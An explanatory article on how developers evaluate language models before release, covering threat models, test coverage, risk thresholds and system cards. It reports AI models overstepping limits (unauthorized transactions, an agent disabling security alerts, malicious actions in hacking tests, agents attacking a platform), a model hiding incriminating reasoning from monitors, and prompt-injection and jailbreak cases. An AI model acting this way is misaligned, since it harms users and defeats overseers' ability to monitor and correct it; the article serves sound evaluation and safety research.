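# Safety evaluation of language models before release: coverage, risk limits, order of steps and use of the findings

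## What is a pre-deployment safety evaluation, and what decision does it serve?

A pre-deployment safety evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before anyone puts the model into use. These evaluations centre on large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and software agents that write code or operate a computer. Developers run most of the tests and give some outside specialists early access to run their own. The testers look for ways the model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, by attacking computer networks or by deceiving the people who rely on it. Their results inform the decision about whether to release the model, in what form and to whom.

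Developers need such tests because a language model's abilities emerge from training instead of being designed one by one. Developers often learn only after training what a model can do, including things nobody intended.

### From training to release

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Its errors lead to small adjustments of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, lists the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as sources for this collection. After pretraining, the network can continue a passage but is an erratic assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, keep to the developer's rules and refuse certain requests. According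 to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train its models to reason at length before they answer.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. The last snapshot under consideration for launch is the release candidate. Evaluators also test earlier snapshots. Anthropic, for example, tests several during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to measure underlying ability, which refusals would otherwise hide.

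OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much refusals and deliberately incomplete replies can lower a model's score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the expert benchmark of 80%. Many of the other responses were refusals or deliberately incomplete, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's actual knowledge lies somewhere between the two figures, so the test doesn't establish whether it reaches the expert benchmark.

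Customers use the release candidate together with whatever the developer has added around it, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), monitoring and access rules. So one model can become several products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for approved users.

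A test result therefore needs a label identifying the version tested. The specialists who tested whether Mythos 5.1 would help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic considers that snapshot representative, and it probably is, but readers can't verify this. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is trained to refuse, without the classifiers that protect the product. These tests therefore measure only one of several layers of protection.

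### Capability, propensity and safeguards

An evaluation can measure what a model can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), or whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. A model can easily look safe on one of these measures and unsafe on another.

A locksmith's work illustrates the difference between a capability, a propensity and a safeguard. Being able to open almost any front door is a capability. Any tendency to use that skill for burglary is a propensity. The firm's rule that customers must show proof of address before anyone opens a door for them is a safeguard. A difficult lock would test the skill. Honesty is harder to test, because someone would have to watch the locksmith alone in a house full of valuables, preferably without warning. An impostor with a good story and a forged electricity bill would test the rule. If the forgery passes,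 even a skilled and honest locksmith will let a burglar in. A dishonest locksmith who cannot pick locks may never get through a door.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same separation in a real model, since its capability, propensity and safeguards changed in ways that no single safety score could have conveyed. Its capability rose to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Its propensity to misbehave seems to have fallen. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against its developer's or user's intentions) about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One safeguard improved, because Astra resisted jailbreaks better than Sol did, but another weakened, because Astra was also better at keeping incriminating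 material out of the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

The three-way division took some time to settle. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used two categories, dangerous capabilities and "alignment", meaning the propensity to apply those capabilities harmfully. It counted a model's resistance to malicious users under alignment. Developers have since built so much protection around the model that safeguards have become a separate subject of evaluation. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations. The former look for the upper bound of what a model can do without guardrails, and the latter examine what harm remains possible with them in place. Refusals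 are still hard to classify, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen is displaying a tendency that the developer relies on as a safeguard.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model can produce certain information from whether that information would help a malicious person. A model may recite a correct laboratory protocol that anyone could have found in a library. Researchers measure the help a model gives with uplift trials, which compare how well people complete a task with and without it. Even these trials are indirect, because researchers do not carry out real biological attacks to test a model. Every score is therefore a stand-in for the risk, and some are poor ones. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's admission that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind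 it".

### The risk limit

A release decision requires both measurements and a judgment about how much risk is too much. Here, "risk limit" means the most risk that a developer or regulator will accept from a model with given safeguards and access. The term is not standard. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk thresholds", and company documents mostly define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or hold back a release.

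To assess a model against a risk limit, evaluators compare how far it can go towards causing harm with how much risk is accepted. They can investigate how far it can go, though imperfectly, but no experiment can determine how much risk people should accept. That is a choice, and it can change even when the model stays the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, uses a separate report for each part of the comparison. A Capabilities Report collects the evidence on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could still occur, the evidence that each protection works, and the residual risk that remains with those protections in place. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The committee must decide case by case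 what counts as sufficient, and therefore how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic also considers the benefits of its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's periodic risk reports explain whether it believes those benefits justify the risks.

A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still stay within the risk limit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It released the model in both forms because it judged that classifiers, access controls and other protections kept the risk of catastrophe low, though not negligible. Anthropic itself decided that this level of risk was acceptable. Newman and colleagues object to this arrangement. They argue that government, academia and civil society should help set the thresholds because the public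 bears the risk.

### The possible decisions

An assessment can lead to any of five outcomes.

- The developer releases the model without special protections. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models had so far been too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even with no safeguards at all.
- It releases the model with safeguards that match the danger, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and OpenAI with Astra.
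- It releases the model, or a less restricted form of it, to vetted users only. Mythos 5.1 went to individuals and organisations that Anthropic had checked.
- It delays. The developer uses the time to test further, repair what the tests exposed and test again.
- It does not release the model. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risks even in a restricted and scaled-back deployment.

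Developers can combine these or move from one to another. Shevlane and colleagues expected safe deployment to be gradual, with a small early release supplying evidence for a wider one. They also advised developers against firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates, since such promises make it harder to delay a release.

At OpenAI, evaluators supply evidence for a deployment decision that the company's leadership makes. The Safety Advisory Group may recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Leadership, which has a product to launch, then accepts or rejects the recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee.

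The decision can also come well before a public launch. A developer's own staff use new models early, often as coding agents with access to sensitive systems, which is already a deployment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on early tests of Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level. Before it had a firm finding, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It cited the Astra results and a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff could use Astra widely as a coding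 agent only after it had passed an alignment evaluation and gone through a period of restricted use. OpenAI released Astra publicly on 3 September.

### Origins, safety frameworks and system cards

Before anyone had set out a general scheme for such testing, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude model could spread and sustain themselves without human help. It tested both models before their wider release. In May 2023 Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed making such tests a regular part of AI governance. They pointed out that safety standards for drugs, airliners and cars already depend on assessing new products. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's awareness of whether it is being tested. They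 wanted the results to inform decisions about training and security as well as release. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody can foresee every route to harm.

The paper also urged developers to write internal policies for responding to the results. These policies, now known as safety frameworks, are standing documents written before the model in question exists. They state which dangers a company tracks, what level of ability would call for stronger protection, and who decides. Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version paired levels of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI followed in December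 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind later published its own framework. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies evaluations as a large component of all three and argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind them.

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but GovAI counts them among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers now write some frameworks to meet legal requirements, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU.

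A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations, published at release. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and the model's possible welfare. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models, and each new card states what its model changes in the latest report.

System cards are the main public record of what a developer tested, but the developer writes them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that there can be little detail about how a company reached its results. Cards can also change after launch. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates within a month, adding to its account of the limits of the alignment tests and correcting health scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured evaluation.

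## What should the evaluation cover?

An evaluation should cover the ways a particular model could plausibly cause harm, given what it can do, who will use it and what they will connect it to. Evaluators can easily run whatever tests already exist instead. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, published since 2018. Evaluators of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues combined five benchmarks, on subjects such as fraud, harassment and discrimination, and ran them on 24 models. Shared benchmarks like these let people compare models, but a developer whose model does well on them can still overlook a danger in its own product.

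### From a harm to a test

Evaluators can derive their tests from the harms a model could cause. They list these harms and write a threat model for each, describing how the model's use or misbehaviour could lead to the harm. Then they find the step where the model could make a difference and choose a test for that step.

A threat model needs a realistic attacker. The Frontier Model Forum advises against assuming one with unlimited resources, and gives the examples of someone who abuses paid access to a model, or who has stolen its weights but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. To find which step toward harm matters, evaluators often have to ask what the model adds to the means people already have. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls this marginal risk. For other harms, the comparison is irrelevant. For example, a company that screens job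 applicants with a biased model has a problem even if the alternatives are worse.

Anthropic's weapons tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 follow this derivation fairly closely and address two threat models. In CB-1, people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team develops a new one. For CB-1, Anthropic used long tasks and image-based questions about known viruses. Anthropic believes the main obstacle to CB-2 is a shortage of world-class specialists, so it tested whether the model could stand in for one. One test was a biological design problem that 57 skilled people had also attempted.

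Comparing the tests with the threat models also reveals gaps. All of Anthropic's automated weapons tests concern biology. For chemical weapons, it relied on experts who worked with the model. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. Anthropic also plans to retire one of its DNA design tests because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a living cell.

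Evaluators can check some of the conditions for harm without testing the model. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI has three conditions: people rely heavily on the system, it has access to sensitive assets, and it can pursue goals on its own while hiding what it does. A company can establish the first two by looking at how it uses the model. Only the third requires an experiment, such as giving the model a secret side task and checking whether a monitor notices.

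The list of threat models may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient". That claim deserves an explicit defence, because a model could pass every test and still cause harm in a way that nobody thought to test.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email, accounting software and bank account, and asks it to pay suppliers. The company could lose money to a fraudster or pay the same invoice twice. The agent could leak suppliers' bank details or help a dishonest employee steal. It could also leave honest suppliers waiting for their money.

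A fraudster might find out who supplies a company and send it a convincing invoice with new bank details. If the company's agent reads the invoice, updates the supplier's record and orders the payment, the money will be gone by the time the real supplier complains. Fraudsters could forge invoices long before language models existed, and the bank carries out the order whoever gives it. The agent matters most when it changes the bank details, the step at which a careful clerk would telephone the supplier.

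The test should recreate the situation in which an agent must decide whether to pay an invoice that may be forged. Anthropic's engineers describe a test of an agent as a task, a set of tools, an environment, and a grader that checks the outcome. Here the task is to pay this week's invoices, the tools are email and accounting software, and the environment is a simulated company with a history of past payments. Some of the invoices are forged, and a few of the genuine ones come from suppliers who have changed banks. The grader checks the simulated bank account instead of the agent's own report, since the agent might claim to have held a payment that it sent. The agent fails if it pays an account that nobody has confirmed, or if it holds up a genuine invoice after the supplier has confirmed the change.

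The company's other worries lead to different tests:

- An invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the supplier list. This tests resistance to prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads while working hijacks it.
- An employee asks the agent to split a payment so that each half stays below the approval limit. This tests its response to a harmful request.
- A manager writes "clear the backlog", and the backlog includes an invoice in dispute. This tests whether the agent oversteps when nobody means any harm.
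- The bank's system is down and a payment fails. This tests whether the agent admits it.

The Forum recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate attack. Ordinary use matters in this example because the manager and the broken banking system could cost the company money without any attacker.

OpenAI ran comparable tests on GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but a safe way to finish every task. Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions was 6.8%, compared with 38.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. Most of Sol's improvement came from a page of instructions that a business customer might leave out or rewrite. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates do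 not predict losses at an ordinary company, but they are a good reason for a finance department to keep a human approval step.

### Two developers' coverage

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 moves from catastrophic risks to everyday ones. OpenAI's card for Astra starts with the company's safeguards for internal use, then covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and health, and then alignment and monitoring.

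| Area | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Expert red teaming, a team exercise, automated biology tests | Questions on practical know-how; biological requests among the jailbreak tests |
| Cyberattack | Four tests of finding or exploiting software flaws; tests of what the classifiers block | Assessment against the Critical level; a trap planted in hard hacking problems |
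| Autonomy and AI research | Diagnosis of real engineering faults, capability trend, outside testing | Sabotage tasks in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems |
| Harmful requests | Single requests and longer conversations, with harmless requests for comparison | Hard cases from real use, needless refusals, requests that include images |
| Child safety | A dedicated set of tests | Six categories of test for users under 18 |
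| Self-harm and mental health | Suicide and self-harm, disordered eating | Simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |
| Bias | Political even-handedness, social bias, election integrity | Not among the seven points of the safety overview |
| Misuse of agents | Malicious coding and computer use, influence campaigns | Harmful requests to agents, including agents that use plugins |
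| Prompt injection | Attacks during coding, computer use and browsing | Attacks by users and by third-party content |
| Honesty | Factual errors, honesty under pressure, copied answers | Errors that users had reported, false claims of finished work, a missing search tool |
| Alignment | Automated audit, review of training data, monitoring of internal use, analysis of the model's internals | Respect for restrictions, workplace tasks, contact between agents, replayed internal tasks |

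Developers can use the same heading for different tests. OpenAI's tests for under-18s treat the young person as the user and cover sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and access to age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists child exploitation among the subjects of its safety tests. This is a different danger with different perpetrators, so a developer could do well on one set of tests and badly on the other. Similar tests also appear under different headings. Both companies measure how well a model can control its written reasoning, but Anthropic puts this under evading safeguards, while OpenAI puts it in a separate chapter on monitoring.

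Anthropic's card has a chapter on the model's possible welfare and separate sections on political bias and elections. OpenAI's seven-point safety overview includes none of these subjects. It also omits biological weapons, though OpenAI did test for them. OpenAI has dedicated tests of unwanted contact between agents and a separate test of emotional reliance, meaning a user's unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Anthropic's card has no heading for unwanted contact between agents, and its headings on mental health cover only self-harm and eating disorders.

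### The industry's taxonomy and the EU's list

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy classifies tests by method and purpose instead of by harm. Its methods are benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and controlled trials with human participants. It also distinguishes between maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. In its example of an uplift study, one group does a laboratory task with an AI model and the comparison group does it with web search. The Forum advises repeating safeguard tests whenever a developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

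Evaluators can use the taxonomy to check each entry on their list of harms. For cyberattacks, Anthropic measured what Mythos 5.1 could do with its safeguards off, then how well the classifiers around Fable 5.1 caught harmful requests. Anthropic's cyber chapter has no heading for a trial comparing human attackers with and without the model. A reader therefore learns a lot about what the model can do alone, but less about how much it would help a competent criminal.

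Much of both companies' alignment testing fits the taxonomy poorly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. No attacker was involved, and the mistake needed no exceptional ability. The Forum counts behaviour as a subject of safety evaluation, but its three purposes for evaluation centre on dangerous abilities and safeguards against their misuse.

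The European Union starts from harms. The Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
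- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The four named risks leave out most of the problems an ordinary user might run into. A developer that tested only for those four would not test for self-harm, bias or child safety.

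An evaluation can include a test for a named risk and still leave the level of that risk unclear. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range of the company's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have reached its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated. The Mythos 5.1 card has no heading for radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic includes them among the high-risk subjects it assesses with governments and private companies.

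### Deciding what counts as failure

Once evaluators have chosen a step to test, they must decide which responses count as failures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on this. It defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input, so its advice applies mainly to tests of behaviour, such as responses to harmful requests, and less to tests of capability.

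Anthropic recommends defining the question before running any tests. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for outside researchers seeking grants, adds that a complicated judgment may need several separate pass-or-fail scores. For example, someone who mentions suicide needs a reply that recognises their distress, omits dangerous detail and points towards help. A single overall score could hide a failure on one of these if the reply did well on the other two. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a similar weakness in AI graders, which may pass a harmful reply because it includes a warning. Anthropic wants developers to check such graders against human experts. It also asks them to distinguish tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a change affected its behaviour. OpenAI's comparison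 with and without the confirmation policy is the second kind.

The evaluation should also test whole conversations. Business Standard recounts Anthropic's example of a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and adapt to each answer, so the conversation can differ each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

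This rule makes a large difference to the score. Suppose a model responds acceptably 99% of the time and its failures are independent. It would get through ten replies without a failure about 90% of the time (0.99^10), so about 10% of ten-reply conversations would fail under Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's simulated mental health conversations also run over many turns, but OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that are safe, so the same model would score 99%. Real failures probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would narrow the gap, but the two kinds of score are still not comparable.

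Anthropic's third recommendation is to count needless refusals as failures. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful ones, but it would be useless to a nurse checking a drug dose or someone seeking help in a crisis. Ryan reports Anthropic's view that a flat refusal is rarely the right response on sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the details that would make harm easier.

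Developers have measured over-refusal for some time. *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, from Anthropic, reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. The results for Mythos 5.1 show why both measurements are necessary. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

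Software around a model, such as classifiers, can also cause needless refusals. To measure these in Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations from earlier models, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones and counted how many Fable 5.1's classifiers would block. They blocked far fewer than the previous Fable model's classifiers, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic accepted the extra blocking as a safety margin, though it can keep a security engineer from getting help with a patch.

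### Languages, other agents and surrounding software

Even well-designed tests often assume one English-speaking user and one model. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests points out that slang, coded terms and crisis services vary from place to place. A sympathetic reply still fails if it sends a teenager in Lagos to an American helpline. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a heading for multilingual performance under its capability tests, but none under its safety tests. Developers sell these models worldwide, so this gap may affect many people.

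Agents also meet other agents, and OpenAI began developing tests for this after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents from one of its cybersecurity evaluations had communicated and attacked the platform. In one test, an agent with a browsing task can find a simulated message board where other agents have supposedly left improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements captures communication between agents working for the same user in the same setup of Codex, its coding agent, although it had noticed such communication internally. Anthropic's card includes tests with several agents, but under capabilities, to measure how well they work together.

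The software around a model can even change which model answers. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, so testing Fable's own reply to that request would not show what the user sees. Anthropic advises researchers to test the product they want to draw conclusions about, and not to use the API (the direct connection for programmers) to judge a consumer chatbot. OpenAI says it is still working to extend its alignment tests to more kinds of surrounding software and to longer interactions.

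### Do more tests mean better evidence?

Evaluators could add a test for each of these gaps, and system cards keep growing, but more tests do not necessarily provide better evidence. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes treating evaluations like any other scientific experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims their measurements support. For example, twenty tests of textbook knowledge would strongly support a claim about that knowledge but provide little evidence about whether an amateur could complete the laboratory work.

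Critics say that companies often leave out this reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though many of the results look like strong performances. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that biology tests arguably miss the physical obstacles to making a weapon. It concludes that the tests make the danger plausible but provide no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make one. Epoch still considers Anthropic's decision to activate stricter protections largely justified. That position is reasonable, because adding a precaution requires less conclusive evidence than removing one.

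A sensible reply to the objection is to base coverage on severity and exposure, meaning how bad a harm would be and how often people would encounter the conditions for it. Suppose the payments agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, of which five are forgeries worth €40,000 each, and it pays 4% of forgeries. The expected loss from fraud is €8,000 a month. If it also pays one invoice in 200 twice, and the company loses an average of €400 each time, duplicates lose it €20,000 a month. Testing for duplicate payments therefore deserves more attention than their absence from lists of frightening risks would suggest. Average losses are not enough to decide coverage, though. If a single €5 million fraud would bankrupt the company, it should test for that case however rare it is.

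By this standard, evaluators should sometimes drop tests. Anthropic may skip costly uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. It also stopped running a set of automated AI research tests after recent models had passed the best human scores. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests because recent models had become too good at them. The balance among the remaining topics is also questionable by this standard. Anthropic's card has about two pages on child safety and 27 on model welfare. Ranking harms by the number of people they reach would probably reverse those proportions, though page counts are a crude measure of effort and newer methods need more explanation.

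Developers estimate severity and exposure, and they can misjudge both for a product nobody has used yet. To look for harms it has not listed, OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power and lets them vary tasks until a model misbehaves. When the auditors expose a gap, the company validates the finding and turns it into a regular test.

An additional test is most useful when it puts the model in a different situation. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby, which Astra never attacked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also used difficult hacking problems but made it look as though internet access had been left on by accident. Astra then took malicious actions against simulated outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out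 internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so the institute cannot yet say how it would act on a real network. The institute's test was still more useful than another hundred runs of OpenAI's would have been.

Evaluators also need to decide beforehand which results would change their conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Anthropic's next models, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the company's risk decisions but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by feel. On biological weapons, Mowshowitz wanted to know how high a score would have crossed the threshold.

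## What level of risk rules out release?

A developer can base its risk limit on capability thresholds or on a direct judgment of residual risk. Checking a threshold requires fewer assumptions because evaluators only need to find out what the model can do. Residual risk is closer to what people care about, but estimating it requires numbers that nobody knows well, such as how many people will attempt an attack.

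### One model, two sets of safeguards

Evaluators estimate the residual risk from a path to harm by multiplying the likelihood that someone completes it by the severity of the result. Suppose a model can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen. The developer could release the model with refusal training alone, or also add classifiers and checks on who opens an account. The numbers below are illustrative.

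| | Refusals only | Refusals, classifiers and account checks |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 200 | 200 |
| Share who get usable help | 25% | 0.5% |
| Chance that this help leads to an attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths per attack | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 20 |

If the developer accepts at most 50 expected deaths a year, the model passes with the stronger safeguards and fails with the weaker ones. Its ability is the same in both columns, so a capability threshold would lead to the same result in both cases, that the model has crossed the threshold and needs more protection.

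This result could easily change. If one person in 50 gets past the stronger safeguards instead of one in 200, the expected deaths rise to 80 and the model fails. Other routes to harm also add to the total. If there is a 1% chance each year that thieves copy the model's weights and give all 200 people unrestricted help, that adds 40 expected deaths. The total then rises from 20 to 60, which is over the limit, even though the classifiers work as well as before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found measures against the theft of weights in 11 of 12 company frameworks.

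Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. For Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, it called the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It still released Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can see whether the stated risk has risen or fallen, but not how much further it would have to rise to stop a release.

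### How companies define their thresholds

Anthropic's definitions below come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold comes from its *Path to Astra* (2026). The other definitions come from company frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Threshold | What puts a model there |
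|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | It can stand in for the scarce experts whose shortage is now the main barrier to novel weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, autonomy threat model 1 | People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
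| Anthropic, autonomy threat model 2 | It can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | It gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a dangerous agent when connected to equipment |
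| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1 | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

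OpenAI has two risk levels, High and Critical, and neither rules out release. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model rated Critical brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level.

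Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Its levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The weapons level in the table refers to expected harm, so it already includes part of the residual-risk calculation. It doesn't account for safeguards, because the levels describe a model without them.

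Several of these definitions use an earlier state of the world as the baseline. OpenAI's baseline for novices is 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because each model usually adds only a little to the last. If evaluators compared every model with its predecessor, a long series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one step crossing a threshold.

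Thresholds at different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. That sounds close to OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI also requires success across many hardened systems. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company assesses its models against a separate cyber tier, which requires fully autonomous operations with novel offensive methods and "adaptive persistence". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not reach this tier.

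A company can also change how it defines a threshold. In 2025, a model met Anthropic's higher weapons threshold if it could give substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The current threshold, CB-2, requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the 2025 wording. A threshold offers less protection if it changes as models approach it, although Anthropic says its latest revision tracks the threat better, and the new definition does identify a specific obstacle that evaluators can study.

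METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Meta, for instance, committed to stopping development if a model reached the critical risk level and the company could not reduce the risk. Microsoft preferred qualitative levels because understanding of the risks is still changing, while xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, relied more on benchmark scores.

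The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer that does this has to describe the next limit before its model reaches it. That would partly answer Mowshowitz's question about biology scores.

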